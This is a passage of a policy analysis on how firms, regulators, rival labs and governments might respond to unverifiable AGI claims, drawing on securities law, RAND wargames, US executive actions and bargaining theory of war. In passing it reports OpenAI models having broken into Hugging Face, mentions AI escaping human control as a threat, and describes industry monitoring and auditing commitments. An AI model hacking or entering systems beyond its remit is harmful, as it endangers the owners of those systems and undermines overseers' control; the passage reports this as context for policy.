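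A prosecutor can prove that case by counting purchases. To prosecute a false AGI claim, a prosecutor would first have to show what the speaker meant by AGI, and the speaker could choose the loosest definition in use. Many AGI claims are also too vague to be false. Axios reported that before the Astra launch, Altman told important customers he expected the model to invent new things, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". American courts usually treat vague boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

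Brockman's "I think we're there" is an opinion, which raises a different legal problem. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who called a model AGI while hiding tests in which it failed at most office work could therefore be liable for misleading investors.

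Outsiders' lack of access also makes it harder to sue. Investors who bring a federal securities fraud case must usually describe specific facts that point to intent before they can demand the company's internal documents. In an AGI case, most of the facts would be in those documents. Regulators have an advantage because they can order a company to hand over evidence during an investigation.

Consumer law might let regulators challenge an AGI claim without an agreed definition of AGI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, requires companies to have reasonable evidence for factual claims before they advertise them. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Without having to define "lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay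 agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC could ask what evidence a company had when it told customers it was selling AGI. The company might reply that "AGI" isn't a factual claim, but it would have to admit this about its own advertisement.

The rules are stricter when a company lists on the stock market. It can be liable for an important false statement in its registration documents even if nobody meant to deceive, and the legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares to the public. Its lawyers therefore check those documents much more carefully than they check an interview. If a chief executive talks about AGI in interviews but the documents describe only a capable model with many limitations, the documents are probably the better guide to what the company can prove.

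### What a rival's response would reveal

A rival developer can judge an AGI claim better than most outsiders because it knows what its own systems can do with similar chips and methods. Its response may therefore indicate whether it believes the claim, though there is usually another possible explanation for the response.

| Response | Belief that would justify it | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
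| Dispute the claim | The system is weaker than the claimant says, or the definition is too loose | To keep customers and investors |
| Make the same claim | Its own system is about as good | To avoid looking behind |
| Release a model sooner | The race is still open, and a delay would be expensive | The model was ready anyway |
| Cut safety testing | Losing the race would be worse than the added risk of an accident | It already thought the tests excessive |
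| Call for a common slowdown | AI is becoming dangerous, and others might agree to slow down | To catch up, or to protect a lead |

A company might cut safety testing in response to a claim it thinks is probably false. Suppose that skipping three months of tests adds $10 billion to the expected cost of accidents, but would save the company $50 billion if the claimant is about to win the market. Skipping the tests is worth it financially if the company thinks the claim has more than a 20% chance of being true. But if the claimant already has a lasting advantage from being first, skipping the tests would not help. A claim to be close to AGI could therefore be worse for safety than a claim to have it.

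Checking the claim might not make the race safer either. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a leader who sees a competitor just behind has a reason to take more risks. The model is very simple, but an inspection that revealed a narrow gap between two companies could have the same effect.

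### What rivals did in September 2026

Other AI leaders had made similar statements before Brockman did. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", and Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had begun. No leading rival seems to have responded to OpenAI in September with its own formal AGI claim, and none of their chief executives seems to have publicly disputed OpenAI's. Their own earlier statements may have made it harder for them to object.

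The model updates that Anthropic, Google and Meta announced in launch week were probably not responses to Brockman, because companies prepare such releases for months. There is no public evidence that a rival cut its safety testing because of his remarks, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on Saturday 12 September, got the most attention of any response. He argued that companies must slow development of the most advanced systems to keep AI from escaping human control and causing catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without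 waiting for anyone else.

Altman supported the essay and promised OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*, he announced no definite changes at his own companies. On Sunday he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would launch AI servers into space the following year. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

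Amodei published the essay nine days after Brockman's remarks, but it probably wasn't a reply to them. It followed alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks, and people at OpenAI were already giving similar warnings. The day before the launch, Altman told Axios that progress on safety would determine how fast companies could release models. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in his essay of 6 September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. A company can want a slowdown for these reasons without believing that anyone has AGI.

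It is also hard to tell how sincere the supporters were, because supporting a slowdown in public requires almost no sacrifice. Outsiders learn more from actions that a bluffing company would avoid. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. The promise to accept embedded evaluators is more convincing, since they might find something embarrassing, but how much a company risks depends on what the evaluators can see and publish.

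No leading Chinese developer seems to have replied publicly to Amodei or to the AGI claims. Roytburg reports that one of them, Z.AI, raised another $5 billion that weekend. The fundraising shows that investors were still willing to fund Chinese AI development, though Z.AI must have planned it before the essay appeared. China's foreign ministry dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". Amodei told CBS News that uncertainty about whether China would take part was the biggest practical obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

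The analyst Dan Ives thought that Meta and other developers could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. An AGI claim would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because companies that were behind would have to stop just as the leader said it had reached AGI, and they couldn't check the claim.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

A rival could also give up the race and help the claimant. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is meant to prevent a last-minute race in which nobody has time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

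OpenAI's charter commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and start assisting it, is very hard to apply to a claim that outsiders can't check. It depends on the project's probability of success, and reasonable experts can disagree widely about that. OpenAI would also be a poor judge, because accepting the claim would mean giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That gives it a strong reason to find the evidence insufficient. The other project has the opposite incentive, because a false claim could remove a competitor and bring it expert help. It could prove its case by opening its research to OpenAI, but if OpenAI then rejected the claim, the project would have revealed its secrets to a competitor and gained nothing.

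The promise also depends on another project coming close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI believes it has already built AGI, the promise no longer applies. OpenAI hasn't formally made that claim, so its position is unclear. Its newer principles put less emphasis on AGI, which makes it even harder to say how much the promise is worth.

At least one company has tried to invoke OpenAI's Charter. In December 2023 Verses, a small listed AI company, published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. Verses said it had found a path to AGI through "active inference", an approach based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how brains predict the world and act on it. Friston was the company's chief scientist. Verses asked OpenAI to honor the Charter and assist it.

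The letter from Verses to OpenAI gave outsiders little they could check, and OpenAI is not known to have accepted its proposal. Not accepting was reasonable given what was public. But OpenAI's Charter doesn't say what evidence Verses would have needed to provide, or who besides OpenAI could have judged it.

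## What would the claimant's own government do?

Verses took its claim to a competitor, but a company that wanted money, electricity or protection from spies would be more likely to go to its own government. The research organization RAND has built a tabletop exercise around such a request. Participants play assigned roles and decide how to respond to an invented crisis.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

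RAND ran this exercise, called Two Moonshots, six times. The players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed was AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

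*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another scenario in the series, describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. At the start of each of the two turns, an expert briefs the players, who then discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. At the end they look back at their first decisions. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

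The players in Two Moonshots had to judge technical claims that China could reach AGI in a year and that the American company already had it. They wanted the government to be able to understand advanced AI at home and abroad. They also argued about what was holding AI companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

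Some of these kinds of help are riskier than others if the claim is false. Other customers could use a new power station, but the government can't easily take back classified data once a company has trained a model on it.

The players also disagreed about exactly how the United States would be endangered if China got to AGI first. They wanted a quick way to find out whether AGI gives a lasting first-mover advantage. Predd and colleagues found that players who believed it did favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant skipping the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

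The first-mover question can matter more than whether the claim is true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two advisers both put the chance that the company has AGI at 30%. Emergency support would secure the company's lead, but the spending, haste and tension with China would do the country 10 units of harm. One adviser thinks the lead is worth 100 units, so she expects a benefit of 30 and recommends support. The other thinks rivals would catch up within months and values the lead at 5 units, so he expects a benefit of 1.5 and opposes support. He would still oppose it if a test proved the claim, because the benefit would rise only to 5 units, which is less than the harm.

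In his March 2025 Senate testimony, Jim Mitre described five security problems that AGI could create. The first is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that completely disables an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. That would make being first extremely valuable, though Mitre notes under his second problem that being able to adopt a technology has mattered more in the history of military innovation than discovering it first. The other three problems are amateurs who use AGI to develop dangerous weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself. The first problem is a reason to help a company with AGI and the last three are reasons to restrict it, so a government that believed the company's claim might want to do both.

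### How much role-play can show

Girven, of RAND, says the goal of these exercises is preparedness, not prediction. He reports that his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios.

Role-play can sometimes help predict decisions. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green gave people descriptions of real conflicts, and students who acted out the opposing sides predicted the outcomes more accurately than game theorists did. But his students had opponents who could respond to them. In RAND's format everybody is on the American side, so nobody plays the Chinese leadership or the company, and nobody has a reason to bluff.

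The players may also differ from the people who would decide in a real case. RAND's report on the other scenario, about rogue AI agents, lists 50 places for players across four sessions. Current or former government officials filled 17 of them, including 11 in a single session, and analysts filled the rest. Two Moonshots had its own players, but RAND recruits for all these exercises by career and knowledge, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AGI probably take it more seriously than the average cabinet member does.

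The order of events could have affected the advice too. The players heard about a Chinese crash program before the American company approached them, so it was natural to see the company as a competitor in a race. They might have been more suspicious of its request if it had come first. The exercise is therefore good evidence of which questions officials would ask, but much weaker evidence of what they would do.

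Canada has tried something similar. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, universities and business. The exercise shows that officials at the center of another government took the subject seriously enough to spend a day on it. But CIGI calls the findings preliminary and offers them as a starting point for more detailed planning, so they can't confirm RAND's results.

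The American government has also started to prepare outside these games. In its defense policy act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and plan how the armed forces could adopt such systems and keep control of them. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and doesn't seem to have published any conclusions yet. In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, advised policymakers to develop a way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, much like the one the players in Two Moonshots had wished for.

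### What the law allows

The table lists what the US government could do about an AGI claim by an American company, from the mildest step to the most severe.

| Step | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | No special power needed | The company chooses what officials see |
| Testing | Executive order of June 2026 | It is voluntary and covers cyber capabilities |
| Security help | Existing powers of the cyber and intelligence agencies | The company has to let them in |
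| Procurement | Ordinary defense contracting law | Congress controls the money, and the company can refuse terms |
| Restrictions | Export control law | It gives little power over release at home |
| Control of the project | Probably a new law | The Constitution limits seizures and requires compensation |

A private briefing would be the easiest first step. The company could show officials results it would never publish, since federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. The officials would then have more of the company's evidence, but still no independent way to check it.

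The government created a process for testing AI models three months before Greg Brockman talked about the "AGI era". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

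This would only partly help with an AGI claim. A model could be brilliant at breaking into computers and poor at most other work, so the NSA's verdict wouldn't show whether it was AGI. A company that planned to keep its system to itself would have no release date to count back 30 days from, though it could still ask for an assessment. A company that refused would break no rule, because the order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The government also has a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year.

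A company with a genuine breakthrough would probably want help with security more than any other step the government could take. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, could run it without paying to develop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government assistance. Agencies can already advise a company that asks, but serious protection would also involve background checks on staff and limits on who can enter the building. Many researchers would dislike these measures, and the agencies would learn a lot about the company's work.

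If officials bought access to the system, they could test it on their own problems and might learn more than they would from a briefing. The Pentagon already had a channel for this through the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that it awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. But a large emergency purchase would need money from Congress, and the seller might not accept every use the military wanted.

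The government could restrict the system by requiring a license before the company sent the weights abroad or shared controlled technology with foreign citizens in the United States. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Strict controls would hurt the company, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens. They also wouldn't stop the company from selling the system to Americans, and Congress has passed no general law that lets the president block the domestic release of an AI model for being too capable.

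Government control of the project has some political support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government could pay for such a program and invite companies to join. Taking over a company would be much harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the government would have to pay the owners, and investors value the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The government also couldn't force the researchers to stay, even if it bought the computers and the model weights.

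### The reach of the Defense Production Act

People who expect the government to take over an AGI project often mention the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president direct the supply of materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other orders. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The remaining powers are better suited to helping a claimant than to taking it over. For example, the president could order a cloud provider to put the claimant's defense work ahead of other customers' orders.

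The review commission had this kind of help in mind when it proposed that parts of the AI supply chain get the Pentagon's highest priority rating. If the claim were false, the rating would hurt the customers who had to wait, possibly including a competitor with a better system.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to oversee AI companies. In October 2023, President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to order developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. Supporters thought this was reasonable because the act defines national defense broadly. Critics replied that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industry, not for permanent supervision of a new technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question.

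In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. He could have demanded the existing model without Anthropic's conditions, or a retrained model that no longer refused such tasks. The second demand would have been harder to defend, because government rules generally let a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply. The administration instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the courts didn't get to decide how far the act reaches. Anthropic sued over the label.

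A government could run into the same problem with AGI. If the company already sold its system, officials would have a fair argument for being served before other customers. But if the system existed only in the laboratory, the company could answer that it had no such product to sell.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

Washington took several steps on AI in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows. Hindustan Times published the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

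For now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. According to U.S. Code's *Definitions*, artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A program that recommends films fits this definition, so it now counts as "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The order didn't announce that anybody had built superintelligence in the usual sense.

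The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects what today's systems can do. He had to assess whether it should change or replace the existing definition of AI. A definition with a threshold could have been important for AGI claims, since it would have given officials something to test claims against.

The 60 days ended on Saturday 28 November, and no definition seems to have appeared in public. The adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order only required him to send the proposal to the president. That day Trump complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial". He posted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, but he didn't mention a definition.

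The SEC would have trouble requiring companies to use the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. The SEC could also issue guidance and question companies that ignored it.

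If the SEC succeeded, AGI claims would be harder to judge. Every stock market filing would have to use "super intelligence" for ordinary software, so investors could no longer tell from the term alone that a company was claiming something extraordinary. Foreign governments could have a similar problem when American officials boast of leading the world in "Super Intelligence".

### The accord and the task force

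Also on 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page accord creates no enforceable duties, though Trump called it morally binding, according to IANS. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models during training and use, and both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

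An auditor under this accord would check whether a company's safeguards work, not whether its model is AGI. The auditor might still learn a great deal about the model, but the accord doesn't promise outsiders access to those findings, since the reports go to the company's own board. IANS cites an *India Narrative* analysis that concluded Washington will have to rely on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself.

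On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

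RAND's players disagreed about the advantage of being first, and Clayton has already given his view. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, arguing that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. In Two Moonshots, players who saw a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Clayton's task force, however, has a cautious brief. Officials described industry as the main vehicle for managing the risks, and Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue. Someone who believes strongly in being first can still conclude that the government should mostly stay out of the way.

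The most concrete idea in the task force's reported charter is a possible legal duty for AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists this among its tasks, along with standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. None of the reported tasks is to decide whether an AGI claim is true. But Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that the intelligence agencies have wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton's appointment gives them a better chance of getting it. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, wondered whether it was a public relations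 exercise.

### Proposals in Congress

On 23 September, six days before Trump's order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people would call that AGI. The definition also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The order and the bill define "superintelligence" differently, but neither defines it as AI that far exceeds the best humans.

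The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Under such a law, an executive who announced AGI would be close to confessing to a crime. Companies would stop making exaggerated claims, which would help outsiders. But a company that really had AGI would have a strong reason to hide it, or to insist that its system fell just short of a "broad range" of tasks. The agency would then have to find the system on its own, so the ban would depend heavily on inspections.

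Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a less drastic bill in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy before releasing them. The department would also have to suggest ways for the government to manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, and the bill mentions nationalization as one option. Congress doesn't seem to have passed either bill. Trump, who has promised not to let regulation stifle AI, would presumably veto the Sanders and Casar ban.

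### What prompted these steps

The contents of these steps suggest that Brockman's and Jensen Huang's AGI claims had little to do with most of them.

Trump's stated aim in changing the name was to improve AI's image. He called for the new name in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times connects the order to public worries about jobs and electricity prices. The order describes today's systems as doing much more than imitating parts of human intelligence, which resembles what OpenAI and Nvidia had been saying, but it doesn't mention AGI, Astra or any other model. The AGI claims may still have made the grand name sound more natural.

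The accord probably owes more to the safety incidents. The companies agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A general worry about AGI would not obviously have led to a clause about hacking. The promise of outside evaluators also resembles a proposal Dario Amodei made on 12 September.

The task force seems to have had more than one cause. The possible duty to report breaches suggests a response to the incidents, while Clayton's remarks about adversaries suggest concern about competition with China. President Xi Jinping had visited Washington in September, and the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which would give Washington a reason to put someone in charge. But Trump announced the task force five days after his lunch with the AI executives,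 and the public evidence isn't enough to separate the lunch's influence from the summit's.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the Sanders and Casar bill came while people in industry and government were calling for a pause. The bill's sponsors were worried about where AI was heading, and they could have been worried whether or not they believed Brockman.

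The June order on testing is further evidence that officials respond to specific dangers more than to the word "AGI". Its threshold depends on what a model can do in a cyberattack, and Trump signed the order before the Hugging Face break-in, the September claims and Xi's visit.

The September claims might also have had so little effect on the government because neither Brockman nor Huang asked Washington for anything when they made them. Officials could let the claims pass without deciding whether they were true. But the company in Two Moonshots wanted help, so officials would have had to answer it.

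## What would rival governments do?

A foreign government would have to decide how to respond to an AGI claim it could not verify. Ignoring a true claim might soon leave it much weaker than its rival, while acting on a false one might start a conflict over a system that doesn't exist. The two governments would struggle to resolve this by telling each other what they have, because each has reasons to lie and knows that the other does too.

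### Why governments can't simply tell the truth

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states go to war at all. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose two countries are arguing over something worth 100 units. Country A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A therefore expects 50 units from a war (60 minus 10), and B expects 30 (40 minus 10). Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war.

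Now suppose A builds AGI, which raises its chance of winning to 90%, but B doesn't believe A has it. A expects 80 units from a war and won't settle for less. B still expects 30 from fighting, so it won't give A more than 70, and no deal is possible. If B believed A, it would give up almost everything to avoid a war. But A would want that concession just as much if it had no AGI, so B has good reason to doubt A's claim.

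Fearon argues that wars can start because governments have "private information", which their rivals can't observe, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In his model, an announcement that a government loses nothing by making doesn't change the rival's demands or the risk of war. If a particular statement reliably earned better treatment, every government would make it, true or not, and rivals would learn nothing from it.

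In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected Russia to talk that way whatever it intended. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

Governments also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by revealing its plans, which would have ruined the plans. A government with AGI could face the same problem. If it proved its strength by revealing a new method of cyberattack, its rival could start fixing the weakness the method exploited.

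A government can make its claim more convincing by sending a costly signal, an action whose drawbacks would deter someone making a false claim. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. He warns that such signals can increase the danger, because a government may have to risk war to show that it is serious. They also work less well for AGI. A huge data center is expensive, but building one mainly shows that a country wants AGI, because a country that badly wants it will build one whether or not it has already succeeded.

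Proof of the claim wouldn't necessarily make the rival safe either. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a government may be unable to commit to a deal. A country with AGI could promise not to exploit its lead, but once the lead had grown, nobody could make it keep the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and considers this commitment problem the more serious. If that is right, an inspection that confirmed the claim could give a rival that had been only vaguely worried a reason to attack.

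### Deliberate ambiguity

Some governments prefer to keep their rivals uncertain about their capabilities. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons. The small power may refuse to let in inspectors even though they are inexpensive and never make mistakes.

The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. Suppose an opportunist would gain 4 units from attacking an unarmed small power, and its payoff is 10 units lower if the small power is armed. If it leaves an armed small power alone, it loses 2 units, because the weapons might end up with terrorists. With these numbers, attacking makes sense only if the chance that the small power is armed is below 50%.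 An unarmed small power is therefore safe from opportunists as long as they think it is probably armed.

Saddam Hussein seems to have relied on his enemies' uncertainty in the late 1990s, when he no longer had weapons of mass destruction. He told his inner circle that he had none, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel does have nuclear weapons, and its silence about them may deter its neighbors without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

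In Baliga and Sjöström's model, weapons inspections do not always make the world safer. If inspectors are certain to expose weakness, a weak country has more reason to arm itself before they come. If rivals can't tell whether it is armed, it has some protection without the weapons, so fewer countries arm. But the uncertainty also leads some opportunists in the model to attack a country that turns out to be armed.

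The small power in the model might also be "crazy", meaning more likely to share its weapons. Revealing the weapons can then provoke the attack they were supposed to prevent, because the big power may take the announcement as a sign that the small power is reckless. An AGI claim carries a similar risk, because a rival that trusts the claimant's intentions might still worry that the claimant can't control its own system.

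### A false claim, a true claim and a denial

A government without AGI could gain respect and concessions from a false claim, at least until somebody tested it. But a rival that believed the claim might spend more on its own program, stop selling chips to the bluffing government or sabotage its data centers. The bluff is most attractive to a country that expects an attack anyway, as Saddam Hussein did, and least to one that mainly needs time to catch up.

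A government that has AGI but isn't believed may be tempted to prove it. Some demonstrations are fairly harmless. Solving a famous mathematical problem wouldn't reveal any military plans, but it would show only that the system can do mathematics. Breaking into a rival's power grid would be more persuasive and much more dangerous, because the rival couldn't be sure that the intrusion was only a demonstration.

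A government's denial that it has AGI would be hard to believe because it would have reasons to deny it whether or not it did. In December 2002, with inspectors back in the country, Iraq truthfully denied having banned weapons. Years of evasion had left it unable to convince the United States, which invaded three months later. A government that hinted at AGI to impress investors or voters could similarly struggle to convince a frightened rival that it had been exaggerating.

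### When preventive action would pay

Preventive action means sabotage, attack or coercion to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A government that is unsure whether the claim is true can still decide whether to act by comparing its expected losses from acting with those from doing nothing.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true and L the loss the rival would suffer if it is. Preventive action averts a share s of that loss but causes the rival a separate loss C.

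expected loss without action = pL

expected loss with action = C + p(1 − s)L

Acting is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which gives a simple rule:

act only if p > C / (sL)

If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 10, the government should act when it thinks the claim has more than a 20% chance of being true. If the threat of retaliation raises C to 40, the threshold rises to 80%. If C is more than 50, the government should not act even if it is certain that the claim is true.

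In the earlier example, two experts heard the same announcement, and one ended up at 17% and the other at 73%. If the threshold for attacking were 20%, they would give opposite advice, and the government's decision would depend on whom it asked. If the threshold were 80%, both would advise against an attack. Strong retaliation can therefore prevent an attack even when nobody can establish whether the AGI claim is true.

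This rule implies the opposite of Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a high probability that the target is armed discourages an attack. The model covers a finished weapon that can already hurt the attacker, while the rule covers an advantage that is still growing. A claimant would be safer if its rival thought the AGI could already help it defend itself or retaliate, and in greater danger if the rival thought the AGI was six months away from being able to do so.

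L also depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on this. Fearon argues that even a country with AGI couldn't count on destroying a nuclear rival's weapons in a first strike. The defender could use decoys, keep systems off networks and move its weapons at random, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions. If so, a nuclear power has less to lose from a rival's AGI than many people fear. But Karl Mueller of RAND replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might still strike.

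Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks, each of which changes at least one term in the rule. A country can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would achieve little, which lowers s. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises C. Or it can reassure its rival by sharing information or technology, which lowers L and sometimes p. The threat of retaliation is the weakest of the three against a secret cyberattack, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

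The rule makes the decision look more precise than it is. Nobody knows p, and a government might badly misjudge it because its spies misunderstood a document or its advisers told the leader what he wanted to hear. It might also overestimate s, because bombing one data center won't remove a finished model that engineers have already copied to several places.

Escalation is even harder to express as a single number. A cyberattack expected to cause a loss of 10 units might do so nine times out of ten and start a war with a loss of 1,000 the tenth time. The average loss would then be 109, more than the entire loss the attack was meant to reduce.

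The rule also assumes that a government must act now or never, when it can often wait for better evidence. Suppose p is 30%, L is 100, C is 10, and waiting a month would reveal for certain whether the claim is true. A government that waited would then act only if the claim was true.

| Choice | Share of loss averted if it acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | None | 30 |
| Act now | 50% | 25 |
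| Wait a month, then decide | 40% | 21 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 20% | 27 |

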